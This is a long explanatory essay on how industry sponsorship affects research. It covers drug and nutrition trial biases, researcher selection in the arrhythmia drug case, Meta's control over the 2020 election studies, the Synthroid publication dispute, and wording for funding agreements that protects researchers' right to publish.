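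The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 reports. The two physicians agreed on the winner every time, and the share was almost the same (19 of 21) among peer-reviewed reports alone. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid. However, an abstract counted in the sponsor's favour even if it described the drugs as about equal and gave the sponsor's drug only a minor advantage.

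Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for anything that might have biased the results, and questioned many of the doses. By the mid-1990s, studies had indicated that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses caused side effects without added benefit. Some later trials still allowed up to 12 mg. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its trials, while competitors consistently used higher doses. Trials involving olanzapine often capped it at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Other trials raised the dose of one drug slowly while patients on the other started at full strength, which matters in a trial lasting only a few weeks.

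The researchers stress that nobody has shown that these choices changed the outcomes. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not accuse the companies of deliberately misleading anyone. Their findings do suggest a possible gap in Oostrom's analysis, which adjusted for the starting or minimum dose and so could have overlooked a maximum dose that was too low or a dose increase that was too slow.

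Some of the 27 wins were probably deserved. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. It found olanzapine more effective than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. This supports two of the three claims in the title and contradicts the third, that quetiapine beats olanzapine. When olanzapine wins a trial its maker paid for, the funding may therefore not have affected the result. But a pooled ranking is not entirely free of sponsors' influence if it includes trials they paid for.

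### Milk, soft drinks and juice

The gap looks at least as large in nutrition research, but the evidence that it reflects sponsor influence is weaker. Katan's *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (2007) discusses a study by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had funded the research than when there was no industry funding. Like the 4.05 for drugs, these figures are odds ratios, which make the gap look bigger than risk ratios would.

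The pattern is starker in the 35 interventional studies, in which researchers give people something to drink and follow what happens. None of the 16 studies funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, the chance of all seven falling outside the industry-only group would be less than 1 in 100.

Unlike Oostrom's counts, though, these do not compare like with like. A dairy company that only tested whether milk strengthens bones would get many favorable results without influencing any researchers. Food companies do seem to choose their topics carefully. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40% dealt with physical activity and 10% with highly processed foods.

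Missing disclosures also make the comparison harder. Of the 206 publications on drinks, 130 had mixed funding or did not disclose their funding. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which compared reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, repeated its analysis without the reviews that did not disclose their funding, in case industry had paid for some of them.

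Industry-funded studies can produce results that are unwelcome to their sponsors. Marion Nestle's *A rare exception* (2026) describes an industry-funded trial in which overweight adults ate an avocado a day for six months and took cognitive tests. The results were negative. Nestle, a nutrition scholar and long-standing critic of food company funding, calls such cases rare, based on an informed impression rather than a count.

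### How much to discount a favourable result

Suppose that half of all products are good, and that an independent test gives favourable results for 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 products, 400 of the 500 good ones and 100 of the 500 bad ones get a favourable result. Since 400 of these 500 favourable results are for good products, a favourable result should raise a reader's belief that a product is good from 50% to 80%.

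Now suppose sponsorship turns 27% of the 500 unfavourable results into favourable ones. Then 135 results change, 27 for good products and 108 for bad ones, and the share of favourable results rises from 50% to 63.5%.

| | Good products | Bad products | Chance that a product with this result is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test, favourable | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Independent test, unfavourable | 100 | 400 | 20% |
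| Sponsored test, favourable | 427 | 208 | 67% |
| Sponsored test, unfavourable | 73 | 292 | 20% |

In this model, a favourable sponsored result raises belief to about 67%, compared with 80% for a favourable independent result. Two favourable sponsored results are as strong as one independent result, but only if whatever influenced the first did not also influence the second. An unfavourable sponsored result is as strong as an unfavourable independent one, because the model assumes that sponsors never turn favourable results into unfavourable ones.

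The 80%, the 20% and the half are invented, because nobody has measured them. For simplicity, the example also assumes that sponsorship turns unfavourable results favourable at the same rate for good and bad products. That rate is set at 27% so that favourable results become 1.27 times as common, as in the Cochrane review. The 1.27 ratio is the only measured number in the example, and using it this way attributes the entire gap between sponsored and unsponsored studies to sponsor influence.

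If the gap arises entirely because companies test better products, 72.5% of sponsored products would have to be good for honest tests to favour 63.5% of them. A favourable result would then raise a reader's confidence that a product is good from 72.5% to 91%. Two readers who both accept the 1.27 figure could therefore end up 67% and 91% confident, depending on what they think causes the gap. Oostrom's results suggest that both explanations are partly right, at least for psychiatric drugs.

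Selective publication needs a different calculation. If a company tests each product once, honestly, and hides some of the failures, a published favourable result still means an 80% chance that the product is good. If it tests each product twice and publishes only a success, a good product will produce at least one success 96% of the time and a bad one 36% of the time. A favourable result then means about a 73% chance that the product is good, so it helps to know how many tests the company ran.

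### Sponsored work without the sponsor's input

No study appears to have measured the results of sponsored research done under a no-input clause. The figures above average over all kinds of sponsored work, and the company was probably directly involved in most of it. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if the company funded the trial, employed one of its authors, or had some other tie that the authors declared. Measuring the clause's effect would require many trials in which the company verifiably had no input. Rasmussen and colleagues found eight such trials out of 200, which suggests that they are scarce.

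One such trial in the antipsychotics study compared four drugs. A company provided supplemental funding but had no input into collecting or reporting the data. Heres and colleagues left the trial out of their count of winners, so it doesn't help to show whether the clause works. They did include it in their search for possible bias, and listed it among the trials with questionable risperidone doses and dose increases. Either the company had some say in the design, which the description does not rule out, or independent researchers made the same debatable choices on their own, which Heres and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper can happen.

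A subgroup analysis that Nejstgaard and colleagues planned in advance comes closest to testing the clause. They separated studies of commercial funding as such from studies of the risk that the funder influenced the trial. For funding as such, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), which is no sign of exaggeration. Where the risk of influence was high, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), meaning that trials exaggerated benefits by about 12%. Chance would not easily explain the difference. If these figures are right, a company biases results mainly by getting involved in the trial rather than by funding it, which is the assumption behind a no-input clause.

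This calls for caution because the 1.06 covers commercially funded trials in general, not just those without company input. If companies take part in most of those trials, some of the 12% should have shown up in the 1.06 too. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the preliminary 0.90 from COMFIT, which concerned commercial funding as such. The researchers note that their results conflict with earlier findings and need confirmation.

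The effect of a no-input clause has to be inferred from the separate stages of a study. A clause that the parties honour keeps the company out of the analysis and the wording of conclusions. If it also covers publication, the company cannot bury a result, which may be the largest single source of the gap between sponsored and independent results. The company still chooses the products, questions and researchers, so a favourable result deserves some discount, though a smaller one than the average sponsored result. If the clause prevented half of the reversals in the worked example, a favourable result would raise belief to about 73%, compared with 67% for ordinary sponsored work and 80% for an independent test. The figure of half is a guess, and the discount should shrink only if the reader has some reason, beyond the authors' word, to think that the company stayed out.

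## Influence that remains when the sponsor has no input

A company that signs a full no-input clause and honours it still decides which researchers to pay, what to pay them to study, and whether to pay them again. If they need data that only the company holds, it also decides how much they get. When the paper comes out, the company can publicise it or keep quiet about it.

### Choosing researchers whose methods suit the sponsor

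The Harvard professor Bernard Lown proposed that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, could prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the drugs might also make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Other cardiologists, notably Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped. Testing for that took days or weeks, whereas a survival trial took years and cost far more.

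*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference they held on how the US drug regulator should evaluate arrhythmia drugs. One speaker called survival trials unreasonably expensive, another argued against using Lown's system for grading patients' risk, and Morganroth explained how to analyse arrhythmia data. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present. In the early 1980s counting irregular beats became the default method, even for researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial called CAST showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then they had probably killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

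A no-input clause would have done little to prevent this. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his views. The companies paid him because he already held those views. The funding helped researchers like him publish more, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on the regulator's advisory panels. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection.

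It is hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to company money, because counting irregular beats was quick and cheap and would have attracted researchers anyway. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer model in which funding cannot corrupt anyone, to see whether selection alone could mislead a field.

The model has 20 researchers and two options, a drug and no treatment. In the main simulations patients recover 45% of the time with the drug and 50% without it, so the drug does harm. Researchers use different methods, which the model represents by giving each of them slightly different apparent success rates, drawn at random from a bell curve around the true ones. A researcher who counts irregular beats, for example, might see more successes with the drug than one who counts deaths. Each round then has four steps:

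1. Each researcher tests whichever option they currently think is better, in 50 to 100 trials depending on how productive they are.
2. They update their beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. They use their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, this means anyone who would see it succeed more than 48% of the time.
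4. There is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer takes their place and copies the method of someone already in the field, most likely someone who runs many trials.

Funding exposes researchers to more results from the methods that favour the drug, and makes newcomers more likely to learn those methods. Even 20 extra trials a round for each funded researcher made the field noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and 100 made it less likely still. If everyone used the same method, the company had no basis for choosing whom to fund, and its money had no effect. Even without a company, the field could fail to settle on the better option if methods varied enough, and funding made this problem worse.

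Public funding made matters worse when it rewarded researchers for trials that the company had paid for. Holman and Bruner added to their model an independent agency that supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round. When the agency counted company-funded trials, it gave more money to the researchers the company had picked. When it ignored those trials, the field became more reliable. In the heart-drug case, many of the industry-funded researchers also had grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States.

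The researchers in the model are honest, but they never ask why a colleague gets different results or check whether their own method is sound. Real cardiologists did eventually run the survival trial, and many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in it. The model shows that selection can mislead an honest field, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how large the effect is.

### Ten honest teams

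A smaller example makes the arithmetic of selection easier to follow. In it, ten honest teams measure an effect whose true size is zero. Each team's method shifts its results by a fixed amount, from -0.45 for the lowest team to +0.45 for the highest, in steps of 0.1. If every team publishes equally often, these shifts cancel out and the published results average zero.

Now a company funds the five highest teams, whose offsets average +0.25, and they publish three times as much as the other five, who average -0.25. Out of every 20 papers, 15 come from funded teams and five from the others:

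(15 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.25) ÷ 20 = +0.125

The literature now shows a positive effect, although nobody has changed a result. All five funded teams could truthfully state that the company had no role in their work. Larger samples would not remove the bias, because they reduce only random error.

The average would rise further if newcomers copied the most productive teams, as they do in Holman and Bruner's model. Three quarters of the next generation would then use methods like those of the funded teams. If the company funded those newcomers on the same terms, they would write 90% of the papers, and the average across the literature would be +0.20.

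Ignoring the funded papers would make a reader's estimate worse in this example. The remaining papers average -0.25, which is further from the truth than the average of the whole literature. The gap between funded and unfunded papers is 0.5, twice the actual error in the funded ones. Counting each team once, however much it publishes, gives the right answer of zero, but only because the example's offsets happen to cancel. In practice, a reader would have to judge the methods.

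### Choosing the questions

Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, searched three databases and found 36 studies of how industry funding affects the choice of research topics. In 19, researchers compared topics by who paid for the work and found that companies tended to favour products, processes and activities they could sell. Seven drew on internal industry documents, and ten on surveys or interviews with researchers. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) lists the industries concerned as tobacco, drugs, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said at a workshop that sponsors' research agendas rarely align with public health (National Academies, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023).

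Companies naturally pay for research they can use, and much of it is useful to other people too. The money does harm if it draws researchers away from more important questions, but comparing topics cannot show what they would have studied otherwise. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, a study of biomedical research agendas, cites some earlier work that found industry ties had skewed academic agendas and some that found no significant skew. Much of that earlier work relied on asking researchers, who may not notice the influence.

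Internal documents are better evidence of what a company intended. Such documents revealed the sugar industry's support for research on a tooth decay vaccine, described earlier. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that tobacco companies similarly promoted research into asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so the research could be sound and still draw attention away from cigarettes. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* points out that researchers can examine the industry's methods in detail only because millions of pages of its documents are public. Few other industries have had to open their files to this extent.

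Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in research on social media. Facebook produced a study arguing that its users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing dubious posts. Users' behaviour is reasonable to study, and no leaked memo shows that these companies meant to divert attention from their algorithms. But platforms have also given outsiders far more data about users than about how their algorithms work, so even researchers without company money have had reason to concentrate on users.

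### Hoping for the next contract

A no-input clause covers one study, but a researcher may depend on the company for years. Winkle, one of the two cardiologists who favoured counting irregular beats, originally had industry funding too. After he identified potentially deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. They did not have to suppress any of his results, and a colleague who heard about it could conclude that similar work might end their own funding. Most of the lead authors in the survey by Rasmussen and colleagues had a similar reason to avoid displeasing their funder.

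This pressure can affect researchers who intend to be impartial. The best evidence comes from work on auditors, who check a company's accounts while the company pays their fees and can replace them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The paper calls this "moral seduction" and uses it to help explain a series of American financial scandals.

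An auditor who approves doubtful accounts may be knowingly trying to please the client, or may believe the accounts are fine. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested these explanations by comparing people's public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party biased both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. If participants had only been trying to please, their private judgements should have been more accurate, so they seem to have believed their own biased assessments.

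One explanation is that self-interest affects judgement automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. Self-interest could affect many judgements in research, such as whether to exclude an odd data point or how strongly to word a conclusion. A no-input clause keeps the company's staff out of these decisions, but the person who makes them may still hope to work with the company again. The size of the effect in research is uncertain, because an experiment can't reproduce a scientist's reputation, training or sceptical colleagues. But a researcher's sincere assurance that the money made no difference is weak evidence, since people with this bias would say the same.

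### Controlling access

A drug company needs doctors and patients to run a trial, so some of the evidence exists outside the company. But social media companies hold most of the evidence about their products. In the mid-2010s, most platforms gave researchers extensive access to data. They reduced that access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and have reduced it further since. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used. X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

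Access can also come with conditions that affect the results. Platforms typically require researchers to delete any post that the platform itself has removed. This protects privacy, but a study of harmful content will then miss much of the worst of it. Researchers in Social Science One, an earlier programme for sharing Facebook data, waited almost two years for their data. They had already produced several papers when the data turned out to be missing a large group of users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who describe these cases, found no indication that the errors were deliberate. Still, the researchers had no independent data to check Meta's against.

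In a newer project run by Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, four academic teams are to receive data on teenagers' use of Instagram, but they may not ask for the content the teenagers saw or shared. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's own research found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image issues saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Even if the academic teams analysed their data perfectly and published every result, they could not detect a harm that depends on content.

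### The 2020 election studies

A set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election is the best-documented test of combining strong academic rights with company control of the data. Researchers at Meta approached two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker. The founders of Social Science One had recommended them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes*. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics, all with connections to Social Science One.

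The academics had far more control than most researchers who work with industry. They proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could refuse only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The lead academics decided on the analysis and controlled the text, and Meta could not block publication of any result. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, confirms these rights over analysis, text and publication. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company for the project. Some had other ties, including research grants from related companies and travel to Meta events, according to the disclosures that NBER, a US economics research organisation, publishes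 with another paper from the project.

Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. This team turned down Meta's money and did not become employees, so its members never had individual users' data on their own computers. According to the working paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), Meta's staff wrote the code that processed the data and the academics reviewed it. The academics could also watch on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran an analysis.

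The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Three reported experiments in which the team changed what consenting users saw for three months. Some users saw the newest posts first instead of the posts the algorithm had selected. Others saw no reshared posts, or fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. These changes had large effects on what people saw. On Facebook, for example, the newest-first feed contained 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. But none of them measurably affected polarisation. The fourth paper described which political news people saw, and reported that nearly every link fact-checkers had rated false was seen by far more conservatives than liberals.

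### Independence by permission

The project had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Over three years he attended more than 350 meetings, interviewed 41 participants and read the team's emails and drafts. In a commentary in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta. He explained the phrase in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

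Meta limited which experiments the academics could run. Some wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation or helped people tell true claims from false ones. Meta let them switch off existing features or change the order of posts, but not try anything that needed new engineering. The studies could therefore show whether removing part of Facebook helped, but not whether a better design would have.

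The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One academic team asked for network data, which shows who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another team on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. He found Meta's researchers open and keen to help on questions of method.

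The team planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers also recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. There was a good scientific reason to agree, because the experiments were the quickest to analyse and the easiest to place in a leading journal. But this order meant that the first headlines were mostly about how little Facebook had changed people's politics. Wagner wrote, as quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' overall independence.

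Meta used those headlines to its advantage. Its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the academics had complete independence. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in the company's blog post that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation, as Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports. Wagner pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed that social media was the only cause, and he considered an election campaign the least likely time to find that polarisation could be reduced. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, and held back only after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. They couldn't prevent its later release, because their rights covered the papers and not what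 Meta said about them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also complain that Meta's own researchers used a lenient statistical threshold in a study reporting benefits to well-being, whereas the election team corrected its results for the number of outcomes it tested. In one experiment, people who stayed off Facebook became slightly less likely to vote for Trump. A difference that large would arise by chance 1.5% of the time, which usually counts as significant, but it no longer did after the correction. The correction is good practice when a study has many outcomes, and the academics chose it themselves, but it also suits a company that would prefer to see no effect. Meta would have benefited from working with cautious statisticians even if it never asked for caution, as one would expect from Holman and Bruner's argument.

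### The feed that changed during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised a more serious problem in a September 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The experiment on newest-first feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and used the ordinary algorithmic feed as its comparison. That feed was therefore changing during the experiment, and the paper reporting the experiment did not mention it.

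Bagchi and colleagues used a different dataset from Meta and estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. The original paper had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first one. Part of that difference may have come from the emergency changes.

A rough calculation shows how much the changes could have affected the result. If the newest-first feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. Reversing a 24% drop raises the 59 to about 78, so the normal algorithm would have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, instead of 41% less. The drop began almost halfway through the experiment, so the correct figure may well lie between 22% and 41%. The calculation assumes that the changes caused the whole drop and did not affect the newest-first feed,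 and neither is certain. Bagchi and colleagues also measured untrustworthiness differently from the original team, and acknowledge that their dates do not match the experiment exactly.

On these assumptions the algorithm still reduces untrustworthy content, though perhaps by half as much as the paper reported. The results on polarisation are harder to correct. If Meta had temporarily made its feed calmer, the experiment compared a newest-first feed with a calmer algorithm than usual, and we can infer less from it about the algorithm people see in other years. The academics preregistered their plans, but this did not help because Meta had no duty to register changes to its product.

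The original authors had some protection against this criticism because they had written that the results might have been different with another ranking system. That caveat is fair, but readers would have taken it to mean other possible algorithms, not a change during the study. The editors of *Science* evidently thought readers needed a clearer warning. With the letter, they published an editorial, Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*, which said that Meta's emergency measures might have affected the paper's conclusions.

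In 2025, an article by Krause and colleagues said the project gave an industry partner control over how researchers coded their variables. Two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), strongly rejected this in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* and denied that the research was part of a company effort to absolve its platforms of responsibility. They agreed, however, that corporations have too much power over access to data. The critics responded in the *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that academics who rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers produce findings that others cannot replicate. They added that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

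The agreement gave the academics final say over the analysis, and the critics have produced no example of Meta overruling them. But the right to choose a measure matters less when the company built most of the available measures and holds the data needed to check them. The missing information about the feed is more damaging, because it affected what the experiment was comparing, and rights over analysis and publication would not have revealed it.

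### The case for sponsored research

The election studies could not have happened without Meta. Allcott and colleagues, for example, removed all political advertising from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election, which no outsider could have done. The study had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout, and could rule out all but very small effects on most of these outcomes. The fact that Meta may like the result isn't a reason to think it is wrong.

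The academics have also published findings that Meta would not have chosen. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came out of the same project, and Meta employees are among its authors. It was published, though almost three years after the first four papers, which is consistent with Wagner's concern about the order of publication. Some members of the academic team were longstanding critics of social media companies, so Meta had not chosen only sympathetic researchers. The team also deposited data with the University of Michigan, where other researchers can apply to use it (ICPSR, *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available*, 2023).

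Some of the sternest critics still want such collaborations to continue. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not propose separating industry and universities completely, because companies can provide data that researchers could not get elsewhere and can put their findings into practice. Bagchi and colleagues needed a data-sharing agreement with Meta to challenge the newest-first experiment, although Meta did not fund, oversee or review their work. Meta stopped updating the dataset in 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat their analysis for the 2024 election.

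## Writing the funding agreement

The academics on Meta's election studies could publish unwelcome results because they had secured the right to do so before they began. Researchers who leave the terms vague may not learn what their agreement allows until they have a result the sponsor dislikes.

### The thyroid drug study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), about a study of Synthroid, its synthetic thyroid hormone. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, partly because the company claimed that rival versions were not equivalent. Dong had published a letter favourable to Synthroid the year before, and both sides expected the new study to show that Synthroid was better. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of *JAMA*, recounts what followed in his editorial *Thyroid Storm* (1997).

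The contract that Dong signed in May 1988 set out the design and analysis in detail. It also classed the data as confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". Dong took this for routine wording. University policy forbade such clauses, but contracts did not generally require central review until 1993, and nobody caught the clause.

By the end of 1990, Dong's team had found Synthroid and three competing preparations equivalent. Dong sent the results to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint. The company's staff had visited about three times a year during the study and raised only small problems. Over the next four years, Boots alleged scores of flaws, including failures to follow procedures that were never in the protocol, and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor faults.

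*JAMA* accepted the paper and scheduled it for 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it less than two weeks before publication. One university lawyer had told her earlier that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new one warned that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. A pending takeover of Boots raised the damages the company might claim. BASF bought the business that March for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll. Company employees then published their own reanalysis of Dong's data, which reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge the people who did the study.

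The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996. In November the US drug regulator told Knoll that it had broken the law in promoting Synthroid, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Later that month Knoll agreed not to block the paper, and *JAMA* published it in April 1997, more than six years after Dong had the results. Dong's team estimated that replacing Synthroid with the other preparations could save $356 million a year. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported a cost to consumers of more than $2 billion. That figure equals about six years of those savings and assumes that doctors would have switched their patients at once.

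Rennie was not a neutral observer, since his journal had lost the paper. The company's president maintained that he had stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk. There was also a real scientific question, because average levels of an important hormone were similar on all four drugs but individual patients' levels differed, which could matter to someone switching brands. Knoll eventually argued its case in a letter to *JAMA*, as any critic could have done. Before that, the veto had let it keep the study out of print without having to go to court.

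### What institutions accept and what protocols contain

In 2004, most American medical schools said they would refuse the clause that Dong signed. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) asked 122 schools which terms they would accept in trial agreements with industry, and 107 took part. About 85% would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish, according to the summary in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* by Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016). California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research* adds that 93% would refuse terms that kept researchers from publishing negative results, and that 17% had been in disputes with companies over access to data. The survey recorded which terms administrators said they would accept, and the agreements they signed may have differed.

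Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 contained other constraints, such as a right to review the draft. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the data as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published papers mentioned the constraints on publication (*Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"*, 2006). Of 44 protocols from 2004, 61% gave the sponsor ownership of the data or approval of the manuscript, compared with 50% in the earlier group.

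According to *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009), the drug industry's national body responded by publicly attacking the researchers' integrity and formally accusing them of scientific misconduct. But a separate team, Kasenda and colleagues, later found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. They read 647 protocols with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 of those (86%) the company could block a manuscript or at least review it.

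The 86% includes rights to comment on a publication as well as rights to block it, because the wording was too ambiguous for the reviewers to separate the two as they had planned. If trained reviewers could not tell them apart, a researcher in a dispute with a sponsor would struggle too. Constraints were also far more common when the company ran the trial. Only 14 of the 417 protocols from company-run trials left researchers unconstrained, compared with 25 of the 39 from trials that academics ran with some industry help.

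Kasenda and colleagues then compared 268 protocols with the published papers. Twenty-five papers suggested that the company had placed no constraints on publication. The protocols for 18 of these contained a constraint, though in some cases it may have been only a right to read the draft.

A smaller Danish study, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021), broke the rights down in more detail, using documents for 42 trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Researchers had to follow the sponsor's comments on a draft in 13 trials and could ignore them in 14. The sponsor could delay publication in half the trials, and in 23 it could stop the trial without giving a specific reason.

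Mello's survey and the protocols differ partly because a medical school that refuses vetoes can still accept a review period. They also cover different countries, and, as with the *Lancet* trials, the contracts may not match the protocols. Kevin Schulman, who led an earlier survey of medical schools, argues in Relias Media's *Industry-sponsored studies may need more protections* that contracts, not protocols, govern research. All of these figures are more than a decade old, so they are better evidence of which terms to look for than of how common those terms are today.

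### Seven terms in weak and strong wording

A weak clause can look cooperative and causes no trouble while both sides like the results. The wording below is an example that a lawyer would need to adapt.

| Term | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | "The researchers may publish with the sponsor's consent, which it will not unreasonably withhold." | "The researchers may publish any result and do not need the sponsor's consent." |
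| Review of drafts | "The sponsor may review all drafts before submission." | "The sponsor has 30 days to point out factual errors, details that identify patients, and its listed trade secrets. It may ask once for up to 60 more days to file a patent. The researchers decide whether to accept any other comment. If the sponsor does not reply in time, they may publish." |
| Data | "The sponsor owns the data and will give the researchers reasonable access." | "The researchers hold a complete copy of the data from all sites, and may analyse and publish it after this agreement ends." |
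| Ending the study | "The sponsor may end this agreement on 15 days' notice." | "The sponsor may end the study only for patient safety, misconduct or failure to do the agreed work, and must give its reason in writing. It pays any costs the researchers cannot cancel. They keep the data and may publish." |
| Disclosure | "The researchers will acknowledge the sponsor if it so requests." | "The researchers may disclose the funding, the amount and this agreement at any time." |
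| Payment | "The sponsor will pay the final instalment when it accepts the final report." | "The sponsor will pay on fixed dates or for completed work, whatever the results." |
| Disputes | "The parties will try to resolve any dispute in good faith." | "A named neutral expert will decide within 14 days whether a disputed passage contains a listed trade secret. Nothing else in a dispute delays publication." |

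### Publication and review

Even if a sponsor promises not to withhold consent unreasonably, the researchers still need its consent. Boots had scores of objections to Dong's study and would presumably have called all of them reasonable. A sample clause in University of Nevada, Reno's *554. IRB Assessment of Clinical Trial Agreement for Sponsored Research* has this weakness. The sponsor acknowledges that the institution has an interest in publishing whatever the outcome, but keeps a right of approval. The clause does usefully limit that right, because the sponsor loses its chance to object if it does not respond within 30 days of receiving the draft.

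Sponsors have good reasons to see a draft early. If researchers describe an invention before the company has applied for a patent, they may destroy the invention's value, a risk that *Tips for reviewing clinical trial agreements (CTAs)* raises in its advice on confidentiality. A draft may also contain details that identify patients, or mistakes about the product that the company's staff would notice first. A short review is enough to address these concerns. At the time of the Boots dispute, the University of California allowed sponsors at most 30 days to comment and 60 more to file for a patent. A sample clause in the contract database Law Insider has the same 60-day limit for patents. Kasenda and colleagues accept a temporary delay for patents, or to stop one hospital from publishing its share of a trial before the main results appear, but they accept neither reason for withholding results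 altogether.

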